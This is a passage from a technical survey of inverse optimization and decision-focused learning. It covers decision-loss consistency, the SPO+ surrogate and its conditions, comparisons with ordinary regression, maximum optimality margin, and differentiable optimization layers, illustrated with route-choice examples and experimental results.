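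(expected squared distance between the decisions under θ and under the true objective) + (variance of the noise).

The noise adds the same amount for every θ, so it can't change which θ is best. The distance is zero only at the true θ.

The theorem requires a single optimal decision, so an analyst who wants to use it has to remove the trivial objective from the allowed set. This is not enough when the set of routes is fixed. A and B then always tie at θ₁ = 2/7, and because the decision loss measures the distance to the nearer of the tied routes, trips on either one have no loss. With the 80/10/10 data, minimizing the decision loss therefore also gives 2/7. Babier and colleagues, in *An Ensemble Learning Framework for Model Fitting and Evaluation* (2018), found that the conditions do not hold when every observation shares one linear problem, and concluded that the guarantee did not apply to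 their work. The difficulty disappears when the toll varies continuously, because A and B then tie at only one toll for any given nonzero θ.

Consistent estimation is also harder to compute. Without noise, Keshavarz and colleagues' method finds θ in polynomial time, but Aswani and colleagues prove that minimizing the squared decision loss is NP-hard. Their proof starts from a problem already known to be NP-hard, approximating a three-dimensional table of numbers by products aᵢbⱼcₖ. If the best decision in context (i, j, k) is aᵢbⱼcₖ, fitting the observed decisions is the same problem.

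"Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data" (Aswani, Shen and Siddiq, 2018) presents two algorithms. The *enumeration algorithm* lays a grid over the possible values of the parameters θ and solves a convex problem at each grid point. For linear objectives, it also counts slightly suboptimal decisions as optimal, which removes the jumps in the loss. Its running time grows exponentially with the number of parameters, so it is practical for up to about five parameters. The *semiparametric algorithm* handles more parameters but needs a strictly convex objective. It replaces each observed decision with a weighted average of decisions from similar contexts, then minimizes the suboptimality loss on these averages. The suboptimality loss is reliable here because the averaging has already removed most of the noise.

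### The experiments

Aswani and colleagues compared their algorithms with the KKT and variational inequality methods on simulated data and on thermostat settings. The table gives average results with 1,000 observations. They used the semiparametric algorithm in the test with 100 parameters and the enumeration algorithm in the others.

| Test | Measure | Decision-loss methods | KKT | Variational inequality |
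|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear objective, 1 parameter | Error in θ | 0.0009 | 0.817 | 0.478 |
| Quadratic objective, 1 parameter | Error in θ | 0.006 | 0.024 | 0.296 |
| Logarithmic objective, 100 parameters | Error in θ | 2.72 | 17.81 | 8.19 |
| Quadratic objective of the wrong form | Excess prediction error | 0.0017 | 0.0132 | 0.0042 |
| Thermostat settings | Squared prediction error | 1.31 | 2.22 | 2.21 |

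The inconsistency is clearest in the linear test. As the number of observations rose from 10 to 1,000, the enumeration algorithm's error fell from 0.26 to 0.0009, while the KKT method's fell only from 0.87 to 0.82. Almost all optimal decisions in a linear problem lie on the boundary, where the convex methods handle noise poorly. In the quadratic test, more of the optimal decisions were in the interior, and the KKT method did nearly as well as enumeration. It also predicted better than enumeration in the test with the wrong quadratic form when there were 50 or fewer observations. An analyst with little data and few binding constraints may therefore lose little accuracy by using a convex method.

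The thermostat data came from a building on the Berkeley campus where occupants could change the temperature setting through a web application. The model assumes that an occupant chooses a setting x between 70 and 76°F to minimize

θ₁(x − 76)² + (x − θ₂ − u)²,

where u is the outside temperature, θ₂ sets the preferred difference from it, and θ₁ is the weight on saving energy. Taking square roots of the errors in the table, the enumeration algorithm's typical error on 14,500 test observations was about 1.1°F, compared with 1.5°F for the convex methods. It did better with 10 training observations than they did with 1,000. But this comparison uses the squared decision loss, which the enumeration algorithm minimizes and the others do not, so some advantage was to be expected. Nobody knows the occupants' true θ, so the test cannot show whether any method recovered it.

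### Measurement noise, mistakes and wrong models

Aswani and colleagues give three reasons observed decisions may not be optimal: the record may be inaccurate, the demonstrator may choose badly, or the forward problem may be wrong. Their consistency theorem is best suited to inaccurate records, because an error in measuring a temperature, for example, can plausibly average zero and can put the record outside the feasible set.

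Mistakes in choosing, however, never average zero in a linear problem with a unique optimum x\* if they stay within the feasible set. Each mistaken decision has a strictly higher cost than x\*, so the average decision does too and can't equal x\*. In the route example, someone who should take B can only err towards A or C, so averaging the trips does not recover B. The theorem does not guarantee that the decision loss will work in such cases, but it may, as it did with the varying toll, where the correct route was also the most common one.

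*Statistics with Set-Valued Functions* (2017) treats the case where both the demonstrator is suboptimal and the records are noisy. The analyst estimates the degree of suboptimality along with θ. The KKT and variational inequality methods are also inconsistent in this case, but the paper gives a consistent estimator.

When the forward problem is wrong, there may be no true θ to recover, and an analyst can aim only for the best predictions the model allows. Aswani and colleagues prove that minimizing the decision loss gives these predictions when the objective is strictly convex. For linear objectives they prove a weaker result, in which the predictions include slightly suboptimal decisions. The θ that predicts best can still imply a wrong value of time, as with the traveller who had a false belief about route B.

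The probabilistic models used in AI mostly assume that the demonstrator makes mistakes in choosing, or has preferences that the analyst can't see, and they treat the recorded states and actions as accurate. The softmax also makes worse mistakes less likely, which matters for the suboptimality loss. In the example with the varying toll, suppose the records are perfect but the traveller chooses by softmax, with the odds changing by a factor of e for each dollar. About 11 percent of the trips are then mistakes, slightly more than the 10 percent of records that were wrong earlier. But the mistakes cluster around a toll of 8 dollars, and the effects of those above and below it nearly cancel. The suboptimality estimate is 7.98 dollars, compared with 7.60 with the wrong records. An estimator that is badly biased by recording errors can thus be almost unbiased when the demonstrator makes worse mistakes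 less often.

### Later work on repeated decisions and uncertainty

Analysts often have many records of one decision, such as a patient's food diary kept over several months. The usual methods estimate a separate optimal decision for each record, so the inverse problem grows with the number of records. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi, 2026) fits a single optimal decision to all the records. Under squared loss, the fit depends only on the average of the records. If the noise has mean zero, the expected distance between the estimated and true decisions is at most 2σ/√K, where K is the number of records and σ² is the expected squared size of the noise. In tests with 50 variables and 10,000 records, the median running time was 8 milliseconds. The standard mixed-integer formulation reached its time limit with 100 records.

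They also prove that, in a linear problem with a bounded feasible set, a cost vector drawn at random from a continuous distribution almost surely has one optimal decision, at a corner. The objectives that make a given corner optimal form a cone of full dimension, and observing the same decision again cannot shrink it. The method therefore returns the whole cone instead of a single objective.

For the 80/10/10 data, among decisions that are optimal for some nonzero objective, the closest to the average trip is a mixture of 83 percent B and 17 percent A. Only θ₁ = 2/7 makes this mixture optimal, so pooling alone again produces the tie between A and B. Ahmadi and colleagues add a step that moves such an estimate to a corner if this does not raise the loss too much. When the noise averages zero, this step recovers the correct corner and its cone with probability approaching one. The traveller's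 mistakes do not average zero, so the guarantee does not cover them.

Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi instead report how uncertain the estimate is. They start with a prior over objective vectors and a model of the noise, then use an algorithm to sample from the posterior distribution. When the noise is in the decision, the algorithm solves the forward problem for every observation each time it tries a new θ. The samples give a *credible region*, which contains the true θ with a stated probability according to the model. Under identifiability conditions similar to those of Aswani and colleagues, the posterior concentrates on the true θ as data accumulate. In simulations with linear and quadratic problems, the regions contained the true θ about as often as the stated probability implied, and shrank as observations were added.

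When the conditions fail, the credible region stays wide however many trips the analyst records. Suppose every recorded trip takes B at the original toll, and the prior is uniform over all nonnegative directions. With noise in the decision, the weights affect the likelihood only through the route they predict, so all the weights that predict B remain equally plausible. A 95 percent credible region then covers about 95 percent of the directions that predict B, with an hour worth anywhere from little more than 24 dollars to thousands.

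## Predict-then-optimize losses, 2017 to 2026

In predict-then-optimize, the analyst has records of past cost vectors, such as travel times, and need not infer them from drivers' routes. Let c be the true cost vector, ĉ the prediction, and x\*(c) a best decision under c. When costs are linear, the decision with the lowest expected cost depends only on the mean of c given the context, so the obvious method is to estimate that mean by ordinary regression. But Liu (2026) explains in *Decision-Focused Learning* that better predictions do not in general lead to better decisions.

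Elmachtoub and Grigas illustrate this with two roads whose costs are curved functions of a single feature. They fit a straight line to each road's costs using 20 data points. The least-squares lines follow the data closely but cross in the wrong place, so the solver picks the costlier road for some values of the feature. Another pair of lines fits the data badly but crosses near the right point, so the solver picks the cheaper road in all 20 cases. *Decision-focused* training aims to find lines that cross in the right place, even if they fit the data badly.

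### Regret as a training loss

In this notation, regret, or the SPO loss, is

SPO(ĉ, c) = cᵀx\*(ĉ) − cᵀx\*(c).

In the route example, the weights on minutes and dollars are the cost vector. If the true weights are (1, 1), routes A, B and C cost 30, 24 and 31, and regret jumps from 0 to 6 where the predicted route switches from B to A. The slope is zero on either side of the jump, so gradient descent makes no progress. Binary classification is a special case in which regret is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and minimizing this loss can be NP-hard.

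Expected regret is smoother. In the earlier example, the toll on B varies evenly between 0 and 12 dollars and saving ten minutes is worth 8 dollars. An analyst who predicts 8 + ε dollars picks the wrong route only when the toll is between 8 and 8 + ε. That happens on a fraction ε/12 of trips and costs an average of ε/2 dollars each time, so expected regret is ε²/24. Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith (2026) prove in *The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization* that, for linear programs in general, expected regret grows with the square of a small prediction error if the mean cost vectors have a smooth density. An error does harm only if it changes the decision, and a small error changes it only when the two decisions cost almost the same. In simulations with three feasible sets, regret grew as the error raised to a power between 1.98 and 2.02.

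The direction of a prediction error also affects regret. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) shows that the gradient of regret is the gradient of squared error with the part of the error that doesn't affect the decision removed. With a finite training set, though, average regret is still a step function, so training needs either a smoothed solver with usable gradients or a surrogate loss.

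### The SPO+ loss

Elmachtoub and Grigas derive a convex surrogate, SPO+, by replacing regret with successively larger quantities:

1. All decisions that are optimal under ĉ have the same predicted cost, min ĉᵀx. For any number α, regret therefore equals the maximum of cᵀx − αĉᵀx over those decisions, plus α min ĉᵀx − cᵀx\*(c).
2. Let x range over the whole feasible set. This can only raise the maximum. The bound tightens as α grows, and for a polyhedron it is exact once α is large enough.
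3. Set α to 2 for every observation.
4. Replace min ĉᵀx with ĉᵀx\*(c), the predicted cost of the truly best decision, which is at least as high. This removes the only term that is not convex in ĉ.

The result is

SPO+(ĉ, c) = max over x of { cᵀx − 2ĉᵀx } + 2ĉᵀx\*(c) − cᵀx\*(c).

For the prediction (1, 1) and true weights (1, 3), regret is 2, and the bound still equals 2 after step 3. Step 4 replaces the predicted cost of B, 24, with the predicted cost of A, 30. This adds 2 × (30 − 24) = 12, which makes SPO+ 14. In general, step 4 adds twice the suboptimality loss of x\*(c) under ĉ, so SPO+ is at least regret plus twice that loss.

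Collecting the terms in two different ways connects SPO+ to the losses of the earlier sections:

SPO+(ĉ, c) = (2ĉ − c)ᵀx\*(c) − min over x of (2ĉ − c)ᵀx
SPO+(ĉ, c) = max over x of { [cᵀx − cᵀx\*(c)] + 2ĉᵀx\*(c) − 2ĉᵀx }.

The upper line is the suboptimality loss of x\*(c), evaluated at 2ĉ − c instead of ĉ. The lower line is a structured hinge loss evaluated at 2ĉ, and its margin, in square brackets, is the true regret of each alternative. Taskar and colleagues used the number of wrong letters as the margin, whereas SPO+ uses regret, so the required margin is larger for a route that is truly 7 dollars worse than for one that is 6 dollars worse.

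A subgradient is 2(x\*(c) − x\*(2ĉ − c)), so a training step needs one call to the ordinary forward solver per example, as in maximum margin planning. If the feasible set is a polyhedron and the model is linear, duality turns the whole training problem into a linear program.

The margin also changes the loss when the predicted cost is zero. With true weights (1, 1), predicting zero gives an SPO+ loss of 31 − 24 = 7, the largest regret of any route, while predicting the true cost gives a loss of 0. The suboptimality loss is 0 for both predictions. Every other trivial objective also has an SPO+ loss of 7 because its terms in ĉ cancel, so no trivial objective minimizes the SPO+ loss for this record.

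### Swapping the true and estimated objectives

Exchanging ĉ and c in the definition of regret gives ĉᵀx\*(c) − ĉᵀx\*(ĉ), which is the suboptimality loss of x\*(c). This loss evaluates the truly optimal decision under the predicted costs, rather than the predicted decision under the true costs as regret does. Inverse optimization can use it because it requires x\*(c) but not c itself.

The drawback is that the suboptimality loss uses the predicted weights to measure error, so shrinking those weights lowers the loss without improving the decision. For predicted weights (1, 1) and true weights (1, 3), dividing the prediction by 100 cuts the loss from 6 to 0.06 but leaves regret at 2.

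The two losses add up to a simple expression:

regret + suboptimality loss = (c − ĉ)ᵀ(x\*(ĉ) − x\*(c)).

For the original prediction, both sides are 8. Neither loss can be negative, so regret is at most the length of the prediction error times the distance between the two decisions. Accurate predictions therefore guarantee low regret, but inaccurate ones can also give low regret. For example, if the true weights are (1, 1), the prediction (10, 10) is far off but gives zero regret.

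### When minimizing SPO+ also minimizes regret

Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that SPO+ is consistent if the model can represent any function of the context and, in each context, the following conditions hold:

- The cost vector has a positive probability density everywhere.
- Its distribution is symmetric about its mean.
- The mean cost vector has a single best decision.
- The feasible set contains more than one decision.

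The main step of the proof is that the subgradients must average to zero at the minimum, so x\*(c) and x\*(2ĉ − c) must have the same average. If ĉ is the mean and the distribution is symmetric, 2ĉ − c has the same distribution as c, so the averages are equal. This is also why α is set to 2. With α = 1, the minimizer would be twice the mean, which leads to the same decisions. *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026) proves that the α = 1 version is consistent over bounded polyhedra under similar conditions.

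Without symmetry, minimizing SPO+ can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose a bridge is 5 minutes faster than the main road on 60 percent of days and 20 minutes slower on the others, and nothing in the context distinguishes these days. The main road is then 5 minutes faster on average, as regression would predict. If g is the predicted advantage of the bridge in minutes, SPO+ is max(0, 5 − 2g) on good days and max(0, 20 + 2g) on bad ones. Its average is lowest at g = 2.5, so the solver picks the bridge every day. The loss is equally steep on both kinds of day, so the more frequent good days outweigh the much longer delays on bad ones. Adding a little random variation to the times would make the distribution continuous without changing this result.

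Minimizing SPO+ can also produce a trivial objective. Suppose B is the best route on 40 percent of days and A and C on 30 percent each, and on any day the other two routes cost 1 more than the best one. SPO+ is then a structured hinge loss with a margin of 1 for any wrong route. Because no route is best on a majority of days, the trivial objective minimizes the average loss, as it did for margin methods. Elmachtoub and Grigas give an example with a continuous but asymmetric distribution in which one decision has the lowest expected cost, yet zero is the only minimizer of SPO+.

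Least squares does not require this symmetry. It estimates the mean, which minimizes expected regret whenever the mean has a single best decision. Consistency is therefore not a reason to prefer SPO+ to regression, as Elmachtoub and Grigas acknowledge.

Consistency also assumes unlimited data. In *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*, Liu and Grigas (2021) study *calibration*, which is how close SPO+ must be to its minimum to keep regret within ε of the best achievable. The allowed gap is of order ε² if the feasible set is a polyhedron. The gap is of order ε if the set has a smoothly curved boundary, such as a level set of a smooth, strongly convex function. With n observations, the bounds on excess regret shrink like n^(−1/4) for polyhedra and n^(−1/2) for curved sets, so halving the bound requires 16 times as much data for a polyhedron and 4 times as much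 for a curved set.

Both rates assume that the model can represent the true mean. The result for polyhedra also requires the density of the cost vector to be at least a fixed fraction of a normal density, because a symmetric, continuous distribution can still concentrate around two points. Liu and Grigas describe such a case, in which the excess SPO+ loss approaches zero while the excess regret does not change.

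Squared error also has an allowed gap of order ε² for polyhedra. But excess squared error can shrink like 1/n, which gives regression a regret bound of order n^(−1/2), better than the bound for SPO+. Both are upper bounds, so they do not prove that SPO+ learns more slowly.

*Decision-Focused Learning with Directional Gradients* (2024) approximates regret more directly. The term cᵀx\*(ĉ) is the rate at which the minimum predicted cost changes as ĉ moves in the direction c. The method replaces this rate with a finite difference, which varies continuously with ĉ. The method's error bound for linear models also shrinks like n^(−1/4).

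### The case for decision-focused training

Elmachtoub and Grigas tested SPO+ on shortest paths across a 5 × 5 grid with 40 roads. They ran 50 simulations for each setting, with 100, 1,000 or 5,000 training examples. The true costs were polynomials of five features, but the models trained with SPO+, least squares and absolute error were all linear, so they fit the true costs less well as the degree rose. At degrees 1 and 2, the three losses performed similarly, and least squares was slightly ahead when the costs were noisy. At higher degrees, SPO+ generally had the lowest regret. With 1,000 examples and degree 6 or 8, it also clearly beat random forests, which can learn curved relationships. With 5,000 examples, random forests caught up.

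A portfolio problem with 50 assets and a limit on risk showed a similar pattern, but SPO+ began to do better only at higher degrees. Liu and Grigas used a different portfolio problem, whose constraint requires diversification and makes the feasible set curved. This makes the best decision change smoothly with the prediction, so they could also train directly on regret. With a linear model, regret and SPO+ both did better than least squares and absolute error at high degrees. With a neural network, training on regret did best, followed by SPO+.

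All of these experiments used synthetic data with accurately recorded features. Caunhye, Lu and Martin-Barragan (2026), in *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize*, consider noisy features, such as weather data from the wrong location. They train against the worst disturbance to those features within a set range, and report consistently better experimental results than standard methods.

### The case for ordinary regression

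*Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) compares regression with direct minimization of average regret when the model is correct. In its simplest example, only the intercept of a linear cost function is unknown. As the number of training observations n grew, regret fell like n^(−1.02) with regression and n^(−0.67) with direct minimization, close to the theoretical rates of 1/n and n^(−2/3). At the theoretical rates, cutting regret by a factor of 100 takes 100 times as much data with regression and 1,000 times as much with direct minimization. Direct minimization cannot distinguish two intercepts that lead to the same decisions on the training data, whereas regression uses the recorded costs to choose between them.

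The gap depends on how often the best decision is nearly tied with another. If near-ties could be arbitrarily common, both methods would have a worst-case rate of n^(−1/2). Hu and colleagues argue that near-ties are limited in actual problems, and prove that regression is faster when they are.

Their theory does not cover SPO+ directly, so they tested it on a 5 × 5 grid with degree-5 polynomial costs and up to 1,000 examples. With the correct polynomial terms, regression had lower regret than SPO+. With a linear model, SPO+ had lower regret than regression, although its regret could still be high. With a flexible kernel model, regression did nearly as well as it had with the correct terms and beat SPO+.

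These results largely agree with those of Elmachtoub and Grigas. SPO+ is better when the model is too simple for the data, and regression is better when the model is correct or flexible enough. However, the consistency theorem for SPO+ assumes a model that can represent the true mean, and regression tends to do better in that case. When the model is wrong, SPO+ has good experimental results but no such guarantee.

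Elmachtoub and co-authors reached a similar conclusion for nonlinear costs in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023). They prove that separate estimation has lower regret with enough data if the model is correct, and that integrated training, which minimizes the recorded cost of the model's decisions, does better if the model is wrong. Every real model is slightly wrong, so this result, taken literally, would always favour integrated training.

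Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, therefore measure how wrong the model is. When the model is wrong, the long-run regret of integrated training is no higher than that of separate estimation by maximum likelihood. Integrated training can also approach its long-run regret faster, with deviations of order 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. If the model is nearly correct, these advantages are small, and separate estimation can have lower regret because its term of order 1/n is smaller. Suppose a wrong model adds 0.01 to the long-run regret of separate estimation, while sampling noise adds 10/n to the average regret of integrated training. Separate estimation is then better with fewer than 1,000 observations, and integrated training with more. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven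 Optimization* (2025) also describes the choice for nearly correct models as a tradeoff between long-run regret and sampling noise. The 2025 results of Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues assume smooth, nonlinear costs, so they do not carry over automatically to linear programs, where decisions jump.

Researchers have also built common tests. Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, compared eleven methods on seven problems and published the code.

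*Forecast Projection and Decision Regret* (2026) studies using batteries to buy electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive, with prices from the Indian day-ahead market. On held-out data, a plain average of three statistical forecasts beat every decision-focused variant tested.

Part of the trouble comes from a trivial objective. If a battery must sell as much as it buys, adding the same amount to every hour's price changes no schedule's profit, just as adding a difference of node potentials changes no path's rank. Decision-focused losses therefore determine the overall price level only weakly, and limited training can leave it much too high. Capping such a forecast at the market's maximum price can then flatten the price differences that the battery profits from, which raises regret even as prediction error falls. The paper recommends anchoring the price level before using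 the forecast. One market is limited evidence, but the result supports testing decision-focused methods against strong forecasts, not only against a linear regression known to be wrong. Hu and colleagues add that accurate predictions are easier to interpret and can be reused when the constraints change. The distinction between accurate predictions and good decisions also matters for reward models, which developers may judge by accuracy but use to shape behaviour.

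### Maximum optimality margin

SPO+ needs past cost vectors, so it cannot solve an inverse problem. The *maximum optimality margin* of Sun and colleagues needs only the best decision for each past context. An analyst who has past cost vectors can solve for those decisions first, so the method works for both inverse and predict-then-optimize problems.

The method of Sun and colleagues applies to linear programs that minimize cᵀx subject to Ax = b and x ≥ 0. The variables that are positive in the observed decision determine the dual prices. The decision is optimal if, at those prices, every unused variable has a nonnegative reduced cost. Sun and colleagues predict ĉ as a linear function of the context and require each of these reduced costs to be at least 1 − s, where s ≥ 0 is an allowance. They minimize the average total of the allowances plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients. This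 is a convex quadratic program with one condition for each unused variable rather than one for each alternative decision, and training does not require solving the forward problem again.

For a trip on B, the conditions are that A and C each cost at least 1 more than B. A trivial objective makes both reduced costs zero, so its loss is 2. The structured hinge loss counts only the largest violation, while this method adds up all of them, which helps when no route has a majority. With the 40/30/30 data and no penalty, the average loss is 2 at (0, 0) and reaches its minimum of 1.8 at (0.136, 0.091), where B is the cheapest route. This advantage is not general. For example, if the routes' costs can vary freely and the shares are 40, 35 and 25 percent, the two most common routes have equal costs at the minimum.

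The method assumes that each problem has a single best decision, with as many positive variables as there are equality constraints. Shortest-path problems usually violate this assumption because a path visits only some of the nodes. Sun and colleagues note that a tiny perturbation can make any linear program satisfy it, but the observed path doesn't show which other arcs the solution to the perturbed problem would use.

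When a method uses only decisions, the scale of the recorded costs doesn't matter, which helps when the costs come from surveys in which each customer uses the scale differently. But the method also ignores how much better one decision was than another. In the bridge example, it recommends the bridge because the bridge is the best choice on 60 percent of days. No method given only the best road for each day could determine that the main road is faster on average.

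## Differentiating through the optimizer, 2017 to 2026

SPO+ and the maximum optimality margin avoid the jumps in regret by replacing it with another loss. From 2017, deep learning researchers tried a more general approach, in which the forward problem becomes a layer of a neural network. The earlier layers turn the context into an objective vector θ. The optimization layer solves the forward problem and outputs the best decision x\*(θ), and a loss compares this with the observed decision. Gradient descent then uses the chain rule,

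∂loss/∂w = ∂loss/∂x\* × ∂x\*/∂θ × ∂θ/∂w,

where w stands for the network's weights. Standard software computes the outer two factors. The middle one is the change in the best decision when the objective changes slightly. An analyst who can compute it can train with any differentiable loss, and can learn constraints as well as costs.

### Differentiating the optimality conditions

Suppose the traveller has only routes A and B, and let a be the amount by which B is cheaper than A under the current weights, so that a = 10θ₁ − 4θ₂. The traveller chooses the share x of trips to make on B. Maximizing ax puts every trip on one route, so x jumps from 0 to 1 as a passes zero. A penalty makes the change gradual. The traveller now maximizes

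ax − (λ/2)x² subject to 0 ≤ x ≤ 1,

where λ > 0 is the strength of the smoothing. The solution is a/λ, clipped to the range 0 to 1.

Most forward problems have no such formula, but their solutions do satisfy the KKT conditions. With multipliers ν₀ and ν₁ for the two limits, these are

a − λx + ν₀ − ν₁ = 0, ν₀x = 0 and ν₁(1 − x) = 0.

The conditions must still hold after a small change in a, so the analyst can differentiate them. If x is strictly between 0 and 1, both multipliers are zero, and da − λdx = 0 gives dx/da = 1/λ. If a is negative, then x = 0 and ν₀ = −a. Differentiating ν₀x = 0 gives ν₀dx + x dν₀ = 0, so dx = 0.

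*OptNet* (Amos and Kolter, 2017) applies this *implicit differentiation* to any convex quadratic program. Differentiating the optimality conditions gives a linear system for the changes in the decision and the multipliers. Training needs only the product of ∂loss/∂x\* and the derivative of x\* with respect to the parameters, which requires solving the transposed system once. The solver has already factorized nearly the same matrix to find the decision, so the gradient takes almost no extra computation. If the objective is strictly convex and no equality constraint is redundant, the derivative exists for almost all parameter values.

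Amos and Kolter showed that such a layer can learn constraints from examples. They trained one on 9,000 solved 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles without giving it the rules. It learned most of the constraints in three passes through the data and did much better than a convolutional network on 1,000 new puzzles. They also trained a layer to remove noise from signals. When it started from random values, it reached a test error of 53.3, compared with 16.5 for a standard method. When it started from the standard method's values, training reduced the error to 14.4. The derivatives were equally exact in both runs, so the difference came from the starting point.

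OptNet required users to write their problem as a quadratic program. In *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers*, Agrawal, Amos and colleagues (2019) extended the approach to most convex problems that users can write in CVXPY, a modelling language. Their software translates the problem into a standard form, solves it and translates the solution back. It differentiates through all three steps with the chain rule. They assume that the solution is unique. Where the derivative does not exist, the linear system used to compute it may have no exact solution, and the software returns a least-squares solution, which training then uses even though it is not a true derivative.

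### Where the gradient vanishes

Suppose the observed traveller takes B, and the analyst starts with weights (1, 4), so a = −6. The smoothed layer outputs x = 0, and the squared decision loss, (x − 1)², is 1, the highest value it can take. Its gradient is 2(x − 1) × dx/da, which is zero because dx/da is zero. Gradient descent therefore leaves the weights unchanged. The same happens for every negative a, whatever λ is.

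Without smoothing, a small change in costs usually leaves the same corner of the feasible set optimal, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, as it was for regret.

Curved objectives can have the same problem. *You Shall Pass* (2023) shows that when a model is trained on the true objective, the training gradient is zero if the objective's slope at the predicted decision is a combination of the slopes of the constraints that hold with equality there. Training then stops, even if the decision is a bad one. Each extra constraint that holds with equality can enlarge the set of combinations. At a corner, the set contains every vector, so the training gradient is zero whatever the true objective is.

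Stronger smoothing can move the solution away from the corner. In the two-route case, it has no effect on the solution when a is negative, because the penalty applies only to trips on B. A penalty of (λ/2)(x² + (1 − x)²) treats the routes alike and changes the solution to 1/2 + a/(2λ), again clipped. The gradient at a = −6 is then nonzero for any λ above 6. But with λ = 10, the layer predicts only 55 percent of trips on B when B is cheaper by 1, whereas the exact answer is 100 percent.

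Mandi, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues (2025), in *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization*, measured this tradeoff on a simple task, picking the most valuable of 5 to 100 items. The predicted values were distinct whole numbers, and the best two always differed by 1. With a smoothing strength below 1, the smoothed decision was practically identical to the exact one and the gradient of regret was zero. The average difference between the two decisions was 0.62 at a strength of 2 and 1.17 at a strength of 5, on a scale where 2 means they have no item in common.

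### Unrolled solvers and random noise

Two other kinds of smoothing keep the derivative above zero everywhere. Tan, Delong and Terekhov (2018), in *Deep Inverse Optimization*, differentiate the solver's own steps. Their interior-point solver replaces each constraint with a barrier, a penalty that grows without limit as the decision approaches the constraint. For two routes, it maximizes

ax + (1/t)(log x + log(1 − x)),

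then raises t and solves again, until the barrier hardly affects the answer. Each step is ordinary arithmetic, so a deep learning library can record the steps and work backwards through them. This is called *unrolling*. It needs no derivation of optimality conditions, but the library has to keep the intermediate results in memory. Tan and colleagues found that most of the gradient came from the last ten steps, so a program could discard the earlier ones.

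Berthet, Blondel and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Differentiable Perturbed Optimizers*, add random noise to the objective, solve the forward problem many times and average the decisions. If Z is a standard normal variable and σ is the noise level, the average share on B is the probability that a + σZ is positive. Its derivative is

dx/da = E[x\*(a + σZ) Z]/σ,

where x\* is the exact solution, 0 or 1. The formula uses only the solver's outputs, so any existing solver will do. With independent Gumbel noise on each route's cost, the average is the softmax, as in Rust's model.

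The table compares the methods on two routes. When a = 1, the exact share on B is 1, so the middle column shows the bias from each kind of smoothing.

| Forward problem | Share on B when a = 1 | Derivative when a = −6 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact linear program | 1 | 0 |
| Penalty on both shares, λ = 2 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Barrier, t = 1 | 0.62 | 0.019 |
| Random noise, σ = 2 | 0.69 | 0.0022 |

A derivative that is never zero can still be too small to use. For large t, the barrier's derivative at a negative a is about 1/(ta²), so the gradient shrinks as the solver becomes more accurate. Tan and colleagues sometimes began training at low accuracy and raised it gradually, which tended to help with the squared decision loss. With random noise at σ = 2 and a = −6, only about one draw in 740 leads to B. If no draw in a batch leads to B, the estimated derivative is exactly zero. More noise would help, but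 Berthet and colleagues' bound on the averaged decision's suboptimality grows in proportion to σ. With very large σ, the averaged decision hardly depends on θ.

Tan and colleagues tested unrolling on 300 random linear programs with 2 or 10 variables. Learning the costs from a single optimal corner always brought the error below 0.0001, although they kept the best of 20 settings for each program. They also tried programs with 10 variables and 36 constraints whose coefficients depended on the context through six weights. Training on 20 observations reduced the error substantially in these programs but usually did not bring it to zero. They also observed that the gradient can suddenly become very large near a tie between two corners.

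Berthet and colleagues trained a network to predict travel costs from 10,000 images of game terrain, each with its shortest path marked on a 12 × 12 grid. After a few passes through the data, it accurately predicted the shortest paths on new maps, even though training used only one noisy solution per image at each step. But the gradient of the training loss is the averaged decision minus the observed one, so the experiment did not use the solver's derivative.

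### Changing the loss instead

Mandi and colleagues conclude that a differentiable layer should be trained with a different loss, and they add regret to the suboptimality loss. The suboptimality loss for a trip on B is −a whenever a is negative, so its slope is −1 however far a is from zero. It therefore supplies the gradient far from a tie. Near a tie, it has almost no slope left, but smoothed regret still has a slope and pushes the prediction further towards the correct decision.

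They compared the losses on shortest path, knapsack and facility location problems. Training on this sum or on SPO+ led to lower regret on new data than training on regret or on the squared decision loss, both with an exact differentiable solver and with a fast approximate one called DYS-Net. On 15 × 15 and 20 × 20 grids, the sum with DYS-Net trained in a third of the time SPO+ took and had slightly higher regret. On facility location, it had the lowest regret of all the methods tested. The problems were synthetic and the prediction models linear, but earlier work had reported success with direct training on regret for problems of this kind. An analyst whose only data are observed decisions would have to use the suboptimality loss alone.

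### Learning costs and constraints together

Most work on inverse optimization assumes that the feasible set is known. Tan, Terekhov and Delong (2020), in *Learning Linear Programs from Optimal Decisions*, learn it along with the objective. Their main loss is the absolute difference in learned objective value between the observed and predicted decisions. This equals the suboptimality loss when the observed decision is feasible, but can be misleading when it is infeasible. Suppose the learned objective counts only minutes and the learned constraints include a budget of 3 dollars. If the model predicts a trip of 20 minutes for 2 dollars, an observed trip of 20 minutes for 4 dollars has zero loss, although it exceeds the budget. Tan and colleagues therefore require every observed decision to satisfy the learned constraints.

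The gradient of this loss can be computed without differentiating the decision. With respect to the costs, the gradient is the difference between the observed and predicted decisions, up to a sign. With respect to the constraint limits, it comes from the dual variables, which measure how much the best cost changes when a limit moves slightly. Tan and colleagues compared these direct formulas with implicit differentiation and unrolling, and used each within a standard method for constrained optimization.

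The experiments used 100 randomly generated linear programs with 10 variables and 80 constraints. Six unknown weights determined how costs and constraints depended on the context, and each program came with 20 observed decisions. The three gradient methods reached zero training loss on 60 to 75 percent of the programs. COBYLA, a gradient-free optimizer, did so on 25 percent, and random search failed. When all 890 coefficients of a program were unknown, the gradient methods consistently reached zero loss and the other two made no progress. However, a model with 890 free coefficients can fit a small data set in many ways, so a perfect fit is little evidence that the model has found the true constraints.

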